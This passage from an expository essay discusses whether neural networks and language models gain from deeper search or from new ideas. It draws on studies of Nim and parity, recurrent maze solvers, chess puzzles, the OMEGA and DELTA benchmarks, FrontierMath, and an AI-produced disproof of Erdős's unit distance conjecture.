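Each digit of the exclusive-or records the parity of a column, meaning whether it holds an odd or even number of 1s. Partial information about a column is useless for finding its parity. If one of many Nim heaps is hidden and could be any size, the others give no evidence about who is winning. In chess, someone who can see most of the board can usually make a good guess. A network that has learned most of the rule for Nim therefore gets little indication that it is close. Boards that look different can also have the same "strategic type", in the terms of the online demonstration *NIM*.

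Self-play also mislabels many positions when both sides play badly, because it labels every position by who went on to win. Zhou and Riis cite their 2023 experiments, in which networks trained with a modest rate of wrong labels did no better than guessing at the parity of moderately long strings of digits.

In one of two control experiments with five heaps, they replaced the network with a table that stored a separate entry for each position. The table chose the right move about twice as often as the network, which suggests that the training procedure itself was adequate. But the table's win-or-loss estimates were no better than the network's, so this result supports their explanation only for choosing moves.

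In the other version of Nim, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The network learned the best play, which is to take one counter at a time, within ten rounds of training. Zhou and Riis conclude that parity was the obstacle in ordinary Nim. However, the restriction also made the game much easier in other ways. The same simple move is always best, and the first player starts with 15 counters against 10, so they can make some mistakes and still win.

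The researchers also distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, while an expert plays correctly from any position that can arise. Suppose a game starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. A champion only needs to know to take both counters from the heap of 2. After that, every move removes one heap of 1, so the champion can't make a mistake. An expert must also know the right move when the heap of 2 remains but some heaps of 1 are gone, which depends on whether the number of heaps of 1 left is odd or even.

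Winning games is therefore weak evidence that a program has the idea. In a summary from Queen Mary University of London, Riis makes the same point about impressive performance in general. Zhou and Riis tried one main type of network, with a single layer of 128 units for reading the heaps. They acknowledge that other designs might do better, and they don't claim to have shown that this kind of program can never master Nim.

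### Showing the network the previous position

*Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (Riis, 2024) changed the network's input. AlphaZero's chess and Go networks received several recent positions, but the earlier Nim program received only the current one. This seemed reasonable because the best move in Nim depends only on the current heaps.

A player who also knows the previous position can use a different rule. If the exclusive-or of the heaps was zero before the opponent moved, the player can find the new exclusive-or from the one heap that changed. When the opponent cuts a heap of 5 to 3, the result is 101 exclusive-or 011, which is 110. The player then makes a move that changes another heap by the same pattern. Cutting 4 to 2 does this. It is the same reply as in the earlier example, but the player found it without computing the exclusive-or of all the heaps.

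Riis tested this on 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, with a million training examples. A program created each example by generating a position in which the exclusive-or of the heap sizes was zero, playing a random move, and listing every correct reply. The network that received one position chose a correct reply about 8% of the time, close to chance. The same kind of network chose correctly 99.99% of the time when it received two positions.

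All the labels were correct, so noise from self-play can't explain why the first network failed. This strengthens Zhou and Riis's view that parity is hard to learn, but it also shows that a small network can play part of the game almost perfectly when the input makes the computation easier.

The extra input supplies part of the solution, because the previous position had an exclusive-or of zero in every example. The experimenter had already done the calculation over all 20 heaps, so the network only had to preserve a winning position. In games from random starting positions, where this condition usually fails, networks with two positions won only 59.6% of games against networks with one. With search added, they won 79.5%. The tournaments also included versions from early in training, which probably lowered both figures.

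Riis also proves that a network of reasonable size that receives a single position can't keep playing perfectly as the number of heaps grows, if its number of layers is fixed and its weights come from a fixed, finite set. The proof uses a classical result that simple circuits with a fixed number of layers can't compute the parity of long strings. Many real networks don't meet these conditions, and the theorem concerns a growing number of heaps, so it doesn't explain a failure at seven heaps.

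A second design takes only the current position as input and avoids the limit by using several outputs, each of which recovers one digit of the exclusive-or. It classified the test positions perfectly, but Riis doesn't claim that self-play would discover such outputs. In both designs, a person who knew the rule had changed the representation to suit it.

Zhou and Riis gave the network of the chess program Leela a pawn ending built to behave like a small game of Nim. The network assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one, although a search of only three positions corrected the mistake. They say the network generally has trouble with zugzwang and with triangulation, in which a king takes a longer route so that the opponent has to move at the wrong time. Corresponding squares handle exactly these situations. Their evidence for this general weakness is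 a few selected positions rather than a measured failure rate.

### Compact rules and long plans

Garrido Merchán's ten games, for which a language model wrote every network weight without training, offer a broader comparison. He measures how compactly each network describes good play by counting the exceptions it has to store, and he compares this with the number of moves in the tactic that decides the game. He could make both measurements for eight of the ten games:

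| Game | Stored exceptions per 1,000 positions | Moves in the deciding tactic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nim, three heaps | 0 | 1 | Exact |
| Wythoff's game | 890 | 1 | Exact |
| Connect Four, 4 by 5 | 7.2 | 2 | Exact |
| Tic-tac-toe | 17.7 | 2 | Exact |
| Othello, 4 by 4 | 47.3 | 2 | Exact |
| Dots and Boxes, 2 by 2 | 135.8 | 2 | Exact |
| King and queen against king | 1,000 | 10 | Mates in 9.13% of games |
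| King and rook against king | 1,000 | 16 | Mates in 0.57% of games |

The Nim network has 4,323 parameters and stores no exceptions. It computes the exclusive-or of two binary digits *a* and *b* as

ReLU(*a* + *b*) − 2 ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For two 1s this gives 2 − 2 = 0, and for a single 1 it gives 1 − 0 = 1. Since this network is exact for three heaps of up to seven counters, a network can represent the idea on a small board even when training fails to find it.

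In Wythoff's game, a player takes any number of objects from one of two heaps or the same number from both. The rule for the losing positions is also short. They are the pairs (⌊*n*φ⌋, ⌊*n*φ²⌋), starting with (1, 2), (3, 5) and (4, 7), where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and the brackets mean rounding down. But φ is irrational, and no fixed-size network of this kind can compute the rule for every *n*. Garrido Merchán's network stores 57 of its 64 positions instead. A rule that takes one line in mathematical notation can therefore require a very large number of the operations available to a network.

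In the two chess endings, the networks usually found an immediate mate but rarely won a whole game. Against a defender who always chose the reply that was worst for the network, the rook network gave away its rook in 58.5% of 3,000 games. The queen network never lost its queen or caused a stalemate, but it usually failed to make progress, and only 39% of its moves brought mate closer.

The rook network included part of the method that chess manuals teach, favoring moves that confined the enemy king. A person who follows that method also checks a move or two ahead, which these networks can't do.

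Garrido Merchán concludes that the length of the deciding tactic predicts failure and the number of exceptions does not. His table of games supports this only weakly, because the two failures have both the longest tactics and the most exceptions. The networks for five of the six exact games were also allowed to store exceptions, while the failing chess networks were not. Chess networks that stored the whole solution mated from every legal position.

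The work is also a single-author preprint. It measures what language models could write into a network by reasoning from the rules. A trained network might find a compact method that the language models missed, or fail to find one that they could write down.

The search depth a position requires also depends on what the player knows. In Nim, a player who knows the exclusive-or rule needs to look only one move ahead, while a player who doesn't might have to look ahead 21 moves when facing three heaps of seven. An experiment that varied depth and concept separately would therefore have to establish what the solver already knew before measuring a position's depth.

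## Experiments that train on easy problems and test on hard ones

An experimenter can make test problems harder than the training problems by making them bigger, for instance by adding cells to a maze, or by changing them so that the trained method no longer works well. Some networks have done strikingly well on bigger problems, including ones that trained on mazes of 9 by 9 cells and then solved mazes with about 500 times the area. Tests that require a different method have mostly ended in failure. The two groups of experiments also differ in other ways, so this contrast is less direct evidence than it appears that learning to search deeper doesn't help a model find new ideas.

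### Repeating the same layers

An ordinary neural network runs each of its layers once, and each layer has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. So unlike a person, the network can't work for longer on an unusually large maze.

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, studied recurrent networks, which can. These have a block of four layers that runs repeatedly with the same weights. One layer before the block, *p*, turns the problem *x* into internal numbers, and three layers after it, *h*, turn the final numbers into an answer. If *r* is the block, then three repetitions give

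*h*(*r*(*r*(*r*(*p*(*x*))))).

With ten repetitions, the problem passes through 1 + 10 × 4 + 3 = 44 layers. An experimenter can train the network with ten repetitions and test it with fifty, without adding weights or retraining it.

The simplest task was running parity. The network receives a string of 0s and 1s and must output, after every digit, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. For 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 the answer is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. All the training strings had 32 digits. On strings of 40 digits, ordinary networks with 44 layers got 25% right and recurrent networks of the same depth got 31%. With more repetitions, the recurrent networks got over 90% right. Ordinary networks with as many as 528 layers got at most 53% right.

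The self-play network failed to learn parity in Nim. Parity was probably easier to learn here because the training answers included the parity after every digit, so each parity follows from the previous one and a single new digit. The recurrent networks seem to have used this. In an example that Schwarzschild and colleagues examined, the early digits of the answer settled first, and the last digits settled only in the final repetitions.

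### From 9 by 9 mazes to 201 by 201

The same researchers trained networks on 50,000 mazes measuring 9 by 9 and tested them on 13-by-13 mazes. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the shortest path exactly. The networks solved about half of the larger mazes with 20 repetitions, the number used in training, and over 70% with 25.

However, repeating the block many more times made the answers worse. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this "overthinking" and found two remedies. One, which they called recall, feeds the original problem back into the block at every repetition, so the problem stays available to the network. The other trains the network to improve on whatever it has produced after a random number of repetitions. This discourages it from learning steps that work only at, say, the fifth repetition.

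They tested networks trained on 9 by 9 mazes on mazes of 59 by 59:

| Network | Mazes solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary layers | 0% |
| Repeated block | 0% |
| Repeated block with recall | 82.7% |
| Repeated block with recall and the new training | 97.3% |

The best networks trained with at most 30 repetitions but then needed nearly a thousand. They also solved 74 of 100 201-by-201 mazes and got only one pixel wrong in another 20. In running parity, networks trained on 32-digit strings reached 97% accuracy on 512-digit strings.

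Bansal and colleagues also ran a network with recall on one maze for 50 repetitions, then replaced its internal numbers with those from a different maze. The network nearly always went back to solving the original maze. This suggests that it had learned a procedure that repeatedly checks its answer against the problem and corrects it, rather than a fixed sequence of steps.

They did not identify the procedure, but a simple one shows why small mazes could be enough. The program that generates these mazes leaves exactly one route between any two cells. A solver can therefore find the route by repeatedly blocking off every open cell that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the finish. Each pass shortens every dead end by a cell, until only the route is left. The rule depends only on a cell and its immediate neighbours, which look much the same in small and large mazes.

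The mazes are therefore a nearly pure case of greater depth. They still consist of walls, paths and a goal, and a solver with the right rule only has to apply it more times. If solving them required an idea, the network had to learn it during training, when every maze came with a correct answer.

### Chess puzzles sorted by rating

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 600,000 Lichess chess puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested them on 100,000 puzzles rated above that. On new puzzles from the easy range, recurrent networks found the right move 92% of the time and ordinary networks 84%. Extra repetitions helped on the harder puzzles, but far less than in the mazes.

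Bansal and colleagues trained networks on the same 600,000 easy chess puzzles. Their best networks solved an average of 94.2% of new easy puzzles and 82.7% of the next 100,000 puzzles by difficulty rating. On that second group, the earlier recurrent design averaged 78.8% and an ordinary network 61.2%. These averages exclude about half of the chess networks, which had not learned the training puzzles well enough to meet the researchers' standard. The improvements still helped on much harder puzzles, but performance appeared to reach a ceiling, which the researchers did not explain.

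One plausible explanation is that a puzzle can be harder without being bigger. The board always has 64 squares, and a puzzle's rating depends on more than the length of its solution. Repeating a learned procedure more times might help with longer solutions but not with the other sources of difficulty.

Burns and colleagues ran a similar experiment with language models from the GPT-4 family. They trained the models on puzzles rated no higher than a cut-off, which they varied from 800 to 1,300 in steps of 100. Puzzles rated 2,000 or more counted as hard. Most training sets had 50,000 puzzles, but only 25,000 were available at the lowest cut-off. For comparison, they also tested each model before this training.

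Even training on puzzles rated 800 or below improved average performance over all test puzzles, but on the hard puzzles the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones or slightly worse. In the breakdown by model size for cut-offs of 900 and 1,200, models generally improved on puzzles somewhat above their training range, often up to a rating of 1,500 or higher, and got worse on the hardest ones.

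This fits the results from the recurrent networks. Bansal's best score comes from puzzles just above the cut-off, while the hard puzzles in the GPT-4 experiment were at least 700 points above it. In both cases, training on easy puzzles seems to help less as the test puzzles get further above the cut-off.

These results don't show how performance changes as the required look-ahead grows, because all three studies sorted their puzzles by human rating, not depth. Burns and colleagues warn that a puzzle that is easy for people can be hard for a model, and vice versa. They add that a rating describes the whole sequence of moves, while their models had to predict only the first. A puzzle rated 2,000 that a model fails may be a short mate with an unusual first move.

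The tests on mates in one to five moves sort positions by length, but the network had not trained only on short mates, so they don't show whether a network that had could solve longer ones. An endgame table could supply both the training and the test positions, sorted by depth.

Outside chess, it is even harder to find a measure of difficulty that separates depth from novelty. For a set of language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined an example's difficulty by the smallest model that got it right, provided that every larger model did too. With correct labels and training sets of equal size, training on harder examples generally gave better results, but large models trained on easy examples often still did well. The researchers also asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier and turned its answers into ratings. These ratings agreed fairly well with human-assigned difficulty levels on the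 MATH competition problems, but on some language tasks GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder even when the extra text made them easier.

The MATH levels have a similar limitation, which affects the experiment by Sun, Yu and colleagues that gave solutions only for levels 1 to 3. A level 5 problem may need a longer calculation, an unfamiliar trick, or both. If a model trained on the lower levels gets better at level 5, we can't tell from the level alone which of these it has learned to handle.

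### OMEGA's longer problems

OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark that Sun and colleagues released in June 2025, is meant to separate search depth from conceptual novelty. It has 40 problem generators, templates that a program fills with different numbers. They cover arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry, and logic. Most have a scale of difficulty, such as the size of a matrix or the number of letters to arrange, so an experimenter can train a model on small versions of a problem and test it on larger ones.

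The researchers first tested four existing models from early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. All did well on the smallest problems, but their accuracy fell steadily as the problems grew, in many cases to zero. More attempts helped only up to a point. At the sixth level of a problem about distributing letters into boxes, dozens of attempts produced no correct answers. Yet a short program can solve one of these problems by keeping track of just 36 situations. The researchers estimated that a model could write out the work in about 21,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which is far below the limit of all four models.

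Running out of steps does not fully explain these failures. When DeepSeek-R1 got matrix problems wrong, calculation made up about 65% of its written reasoning at the first level but under 40% at the seventh. It guessed more instead, although the calculations it did were usually correct. In about 38% of its wrong answers at the lowest level, it had reached the right answer and then changed it, much as Leela's network sometimes finds a winning move in its middle layers and then discards it.

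The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters. For each type of problem, it trained on 1,000 examples from the two lowest levels. The training method, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, has the model write 64 answers to each problem, scores them, and makes the better-scoring answers in each group more likely. Sun and colleagues then tested it on new problems from the same levels and on three kinds of unfamiliar problem:

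| Test after training | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same levels | Logic puzzles | Up 61 points |
| One level harder | Logic puzzles | Up 53 points |
| Same levels | Geometry | Up 31 points |
| One level harder | Geometry | Up 8 points |
| One level harder | Greatest common divisor | From 6% to 10% |
| Two skills combined | Most pairs | Little or no gain |
| A different strategy | Most problem types | At or near 0% |
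| A different strategy | Circle constructions | Up 10 points |
| A different strategy | Matrix rank | From 70% to 40% |

In the logic puzzles, the solver uses a list of clues to match people with houses, birthdays and other attributes. The model started at about 30%, and its large gain on harder puzzles is good evidence that it had learned something general about such puzzles. But the puzzles grew only modestly, from at most three people or attributes in training to four in the harder ones. In the mazes, by comparison, each side grew from 9 cells to 201.

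The model could also fail on larger problems that required no new strategy. After training on levels 1 to 4 of the greatest common divisor problems, it got only 3% right at level 5, the same as before. After training on the letter-distribution problems, it got none of the harder ones right. A score near zero therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks an idea.

The difficulty scale doesn't always measure depth either. OMEGA, for example, grades greatest common divisor problems by the size of the answer. To find the greatest common divisor of 21,385 and 2,961, one can divide repeatedly and keep the remainders, which are 658, 329 and 0, so the answer is 329. Multiplying both numbers by ten makes the answer ten times larger and adds digits to each division, but the method still takes three divisions.

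### When two skills have to work together

In the tests on combined skills, the model was trained on two types of problem separately and then had to solve a problem that used both. It usually got much better at the separate skills. Its score on one geometry problem about rotating a polygon's diagonals rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. The gains rarely carried over to the combined problems.

In one example, the model trained on greatest common divisors of whole numbers and on finding the roots of polynomials, the values that make them zero. The test asked for the greatest common divisor of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. These factor as

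(*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4),

so the answer is *x*² + 1. But that factor has no real roots. The published training problem asked only for real roots, and a model that combined the two skills by looking for shared real roots would find none. The solver has to factor the polynomials completely or notice that repeated division works for polynomials too, which is more than joining two practised steps.

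Combining skills raised scores in two of the settings, by about 8 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced both training skills with less relevant ones, the gains disappeared and scores fell by 18 and 3 points. Which easy problems a model trains on can therefore matter as much as how well it learns them.

### A wall in a grid

Tests of a different strategy provide most of the evidence in any argument about new ideas. In one of them, the solver has to count paths through a grid. A published training example asks for the number of paths from the bottom left to the top right of a 6 by 6 grid, moving only right or up and avoiding nine blocked cells. The test uses a 10 by 10 grid and blocks the cells from (2, 0) to (2, 8), where the first number is the column and the second is the height.

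Sun and colleagues want the solver to notice that the blocked cells form a wall whose only gap is at the top. Every path must go through this gap and then along the top row, so paths differ only in the height at which they move from column 0 to column 1. There are ten possible heights, and therefore ten paths.

This is neat, but a solver doesn't need it. The number of ways to reach any cell is the sum of the numbers for the cell on its left and the cell below. Every cell in column 0 therefore gets a 1, and the cells in column 1 get 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The wall gets zeros, the gap gets 10, and that 10 carries along the top row to the finish. The calculation takes at most 100 additions. Even listing the paths is quick, since only ten exist.

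The training example also contains the supposedly new idea. Its blocked cells force every path through (3, 2), with three ways to get there and four ways to continue, so the answer is 3 × 4 = 12. A model that learned to spot such bottlenecks in training would already have the method needed for the wall. Other training grids probably leave more routes open, but the two problems in this pair require only slightly different strategies.

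The matrix problem has the same weakness. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning none is a combination of the others. In training, the model found the rank by elimination, which subtracts multiples of rows from one another until only independent rows are left. The test asked for the rank of an *n* × *n* chessboard pattern of 1s and 0s, for any *n*. It has only two different rows, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …, so its rank is 2 whenever *n* is at least 2. Elimination gives this at once, because subtracting the first row from the later odd rows and the second from the later even rows leaves only those two.

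The model got 70% of these matrix tests right before training and 40% afterwards. Sun and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit at the expense of other approaches, which recalls the chess masters who missed a short mate because they knew a longer one. This explanation may be right but is incomplete, because the trained habit gives the correct answer here when carried out properly. Each of these settings had only 20 to 50 test problems, so the drop represents between 6 and 15 of them.

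A polynomial problem is a much better test. The training problems have roots that are whole numbers or fractions, and the solver finds them by trying a short list of candidates. The test asks for the solution of

*x*⁵ + 10*x*³ + 20*x* − 4 = 0.

The only candidates are 1, 2 and 4 and their negatives, and none of them works. The solver has to think of writing *x* as *t* − 2/*t*. Most of the terms then cancel, which leaves

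*t*⁵ − 32/*t*⁵ = 4.

Substituting *u* = *t*⁵ gives the quadratic *u*² − 4*u* − 32 = 0, which has a solution *u* = 8. Working back gives *x* = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4, or about 0.196. More work with the trained method would never have found this solution. Mathematicians have known the trick since Abraham de Moivre used it in the eighteenth century, but a solver that has never seen it needs a new representation of the problem.

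The label "transformative" therefore covers both problems that the old method solves in a minute and problems on which it fails completely. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a study of whether training on puzzles helps with mathematics, found a similar split when it tested models of about seven billion parameters on 100 of OMEGA's transformative problems. The base model already solved 42 of them before this training. No version of the model solved 34 others, mostly de Moivre equations and problems about where certain complicated graphs cross. That left only about 24 problems on which reinforcement learning could make a visible difference.

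### Other explanations for the failures

A seven-billion-parameter model was small even in 2025, and it may have lacked the algebra to finish a de Moivre equation even when it had the substitution. Size was not the whole problem, because the four larger models also had trouble with some polynomials and with the crossing graphs, but those models are old now. The scores are best read as a record of what one training method did for models of that time.

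A large model's training data may also have included textbook explanations of de Moivre's trick and of the counting trick in OMEGA's word problem. If so, success would be weak evidence that the model can solve problems whose solutions nobody has written down. Failure would be ambiguous, because we couldn't tell whether the model had never learned the trick or had learned it but not used it.

The test problems also often differ from the training problems in more than strategy. For example, a grid grows from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10, and a matrix of particular numbers becomes a rule for a matrix of any size. One geometry problem describes a series of five circles, each drawn on the last. The solver is meant to find the pattern in their sizes, but a patient solver can just construct all five. When Sun and colleagues looked at how the model had gained 10 points on this type of problem, they found that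 it was still using the simple approach, which happened to work on the easier variants.

A cleaner experiment would change only whether the model has to find a new idea. For the polynomial, the researchers could run the test with and without the hint "try *x* = *t* − 2/*t*". If the hint made the model succeed, it had been missing the idea, and if it still failed, the algebra was also too hard for it. They could also compare problems that need a new strategy with larger versions of the familiar problem on which the untrained model did equally badly. OMEGA's results fit the view that training on familiar problems does little to help with problems that need unfamiliar strategies, but without such controls, part of the gap could come from size, wording or the model's limited skill.

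### Whether training can add a method the model never used

The OMEGA results raise the broader question of whether reinforcement learning can teach a model new methods. It can only strengthen answers that the model already produces. If all 64 answers to a problem are wrong, they get the same score, so training has no basis for favoring any of them. Reinforcement learning might therefore only make a model more reliable at what it could already do.

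Yang Yue and colleagues argued for this view in 2025. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises their evidence, which uses pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up or did better when each had many.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose training raises the chance of solving one problem from 5% to 50%. That helps greatly on a single attempt, but with 128 attempts the base model would already succeed 99.9% of the time. Suppose training also lowers the chance of solving another problem from 1% to zero. With 128 attempts, the base model would still solve it 72% of the time, and the trained model never would. In terms of search, training has raised the prior probability of some steps and lowered that of others.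 The extra self-play training for Leela's network had a similar limit, since it recovered only moves to which the network already gave appreciable probability.

Sun and Cao's group, which overlaps with the one behind OMEGA, looked for a counterexample. They built DELTA, a collection of programming problems, and took one family from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a machine that sorts robots by reading a tape of coloured marks. They invented a new programming language for these problems, so no model could have seen solutions in that form. In the family they studied, the program must accept a tape if it contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

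Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters, attempted each of the 100 test problems 128 times and solved none. After 12,800 failures, its average chance of success per attempt was very probably below one in 4,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only complete solutions, made no progress.

The researchers then gave partial credit to programs that handled some of the test tapes correctly. This helped for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no complete solutions. But when they went back to rewarding only complete solutions from that point, the model produced enough of them to learn from. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then rose abruptly. By the end, the model solved all the test problems.

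This is strong evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond what its base version does in practice. It also shows how much depends on giving the model partial credit during training. Partial credit was easy to compute here because a computer can run a program on many tapes and count the successes. Sun and colleagues point out that grading the intermediate steps of a mathematical argument is much harder.

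It is less clear that the model found a new idea. The researchers compare the game's machines to finite-state automata, simple devices that read symbols one at a time and whose only memory is which of a few states they are in. Building one to detect a pattern is a standard computer science exercise, and the model had probably seen many examples. It may have learned to express a familiar method in an unfamiliar language with very few instructions. The researchers argue, however, that the restrictions call for quite different strategies from normal programming. Either way, the training and test problems came from the same family, so the result shows what a model can learn on a new kind of problem when given hundreds of examples and a way to score them.

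DELTA tests transfer separately, with programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a moving container. Harder versions use smaller containers with more collisions. Combined versions rotate both the ball and the container, after models have trained on rotating each alone. Trained models improved on both the harder and the combined versions, whereas OMEGA's model had mostly failed on combinations. They still did badly on problems meant to require a different approach.

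Those problems have the same difficulty as the wall in the grid. In the published example, the ball starts where it will bounce up and down in a repeating pattern. A solver who notices the pattern can skip most of the simulation. But a simulator that works for any starting position should also handle this one, apart from rounding errors, so a failure could come from a faulty program rather than a missed idea.

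Later work with OMEGA turned to which solutions a model should be trained on before reinforcement learning. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared two training sets of 50,000 worked solutions, one chosen for varied strategies and the other for similar ones. One copy of OLMo3-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, was trained on each set, and both then went through the same reinforcement learning. On 500 new problems that required combined or different skills, the model trained on varied solutions solved 45.4% within 64 attempts, compared with 39.4% for the other.

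This result suggests that a model is more likely to find a suitable strategy if it has already seen several, as one would expect if these tests mainly reward choosing among known methods. However, it doesn't repeat the original experiment, because the reinforcement learning itself included problems of the unfamiliar kinds.

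## What AI-written proofs of open problems show about depth and new ideas

A model that solves a test problem with a textbook trick may have recalled the trick. Open problems are better evidence in this respect because nobody has published a solution for the model to recall. In 2026, AI systems solved several well-known open problems, and mathematicians have disagreed about whether the proofs contain new ideas or only long combinations of old ones.

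### FrontierMath, where the authors know the answers

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that the research organisation Epoch AI compiled with more than 60 mathematicians. Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that the problems typically take specialists hours or days, and that none of six leading models solved more than 2% of them. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a solver has less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematics.

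Each problem is rated for how much background it requires, how much creativity it takes to find the key ideas, and how much execution it takes to carry them out. Creativity and execution are close to conceptual novelty and search depth, so it would be useful to know how success varies with each. But Epoch AI reports its scores by tier, an overall level of difficulty, and these scores show only that models solve more of the problems in the lower tiers.

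In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 on a single attempt and 46% in at least one of 32 attempts. The first doubling of attempts added 5.4 percentage points, and the last added only 1.5. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another hundred attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had. For some of those, the other systems probably lacked an obscure fact that more attempts would not have supplied.

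Failed attempts alone can't show whether a problem is deep or needs a new idea. Epoch AI gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would succeed about once in a thousand attempts and need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. It would fail almost exactly as often if the solution had a single step that it proposed once in a thousand attempts. The bound for Levin tree search has the same property, since it depends on the probability of the whole path.

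Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 correction of the benchmark's hardest level, has 43 problems, two of them public. According to the technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, which would be 40 of the 41 private problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it, but that access did not visibly help an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model scored 25% on the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% on the others.

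Open problems were still much harder. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each. Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. The systems had to write complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Bloom had chosen the problems partly for their difficulty. The gap between 97.6% and 3% could therefore have several causes besides the need for new ideas.

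### How many pairs of points can be one unit apart?

The best-studied AI proof answers a question Erdős asked in 1946. Given *n* points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart has *n* − 1 such pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing has nearly 2*n*, because almost every point has four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

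A grid can have more pairs of points one unit apart if the unit is longer than a grid step. A distance of √65 grid steps connects a point to 16 others, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and each sum gives eight directions. If we shrink the grid so that √65 steps equal one unit, its *n* points form nearly 8*n* such pairs.

The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by another such prime, 17, doubles the number of directions to 32. But the grid must be wide enough to fit the longer distance, so it also needs about 17 times as many points. The next suitable primes are 29, 37 and 41, so each further doubling multiplies the number of points needed by a larger factor. So Erdős's count grows faster than any fixed multiple of *n*, but more slowly than *n*^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero.

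He conjectured that no arrangement could do better. More exactly, for every ε > 0, all large enough sets would have fewer than *n*^(1+ε) pairs. The best proved upper limit, from 1984, is about *n*^(4/3).

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture by constructing ever larger sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs at distance 1, for one fixed ε. Alon, Bloom and colleagues simplified the proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026), and in their version ε is about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. At that value, *n*^ε reaches 2 only when *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits, so nobody could find such a set by moving points around on a computer. No single set could refute the conjecture anyway, since it concerns what happens as *n* grows without limit.

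### Letting the degree grow

The proof starts by treating each grid point as a complex number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. These numbers belong to a number field, a system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. This field has degree 2, because each member is specified by two ordinary fractions. Adding √2 gives a field of degree 4, whose members have the form *a* + *b*√2 + *ci* + *di*√2, where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are fractions.

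Extra directions come from primes that split into factors. Among the grid's numbers, 5 splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and one can choose either factor when building a number of a given size. In a field of higher degree, a single prime can split into as many factors as the degree.

Will Sawin, who wrote the remarks with eight co-authors, explains why the obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid looks hopeless. That approach is to choose a different field and take more and more points from it. Whichever field one chooses, the count comes out the same as Erdős's, so the result gives no reason to think that the choice of field matters.

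OpenAI's model instead kept the size of the region fixed and let the degree of the field grow. With the right sequence of fields, one prime (101 in the published example) splits into more and more factors, so each doubling takes about as much as the one before.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each increase in degree multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of neighbours per point by 2. After *f* increases, there are 1,000^*f* points with 2^*f* neighbours each, and 2^*f* is about the tenth root of 1,000^*f*. The number of pairs therefore grows roughly as *n*^1.1. In the real construction, the number of points grows by a far larger factor for each doubling of neighbours, but that factor stays constant, which is enough for the disproof.

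Most of the tools already existed:

- An argument like one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for another purpose produces many numbers of size 1. Each of *f* pairs of prime factors allows *k* + 1 choices, which gives (*k* + 1)^*f* combinations. These fall into *h* classes, so at least (*k* + 1)^*f*/*h* of them share a class, and the ratios within a class lead to the numbers the proof needs.
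- Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to build infinite towers of fields, each containing the last, whose whole numbers do not become too sparse as the degree grows.
- Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split completely. The disproof needs only one.

Mathematicians had also used such towers to design codes and pack spheres, but those problems concern high-dimensional spaces, where points from a field of high degree are a natural choice. Such points are a much less natural choice for a question about a plane. The proof places the points in a space whose dimension grows with the field's degree, then projects them onto a plane.

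This ranks at least as a new combination of known tools on the graded list of novelty. The growing sequence of fields could also count as a new object for people who work on the problem, since Erdős's grid and its obvious generalisations all use a single field.

### Nine opinions of one proof

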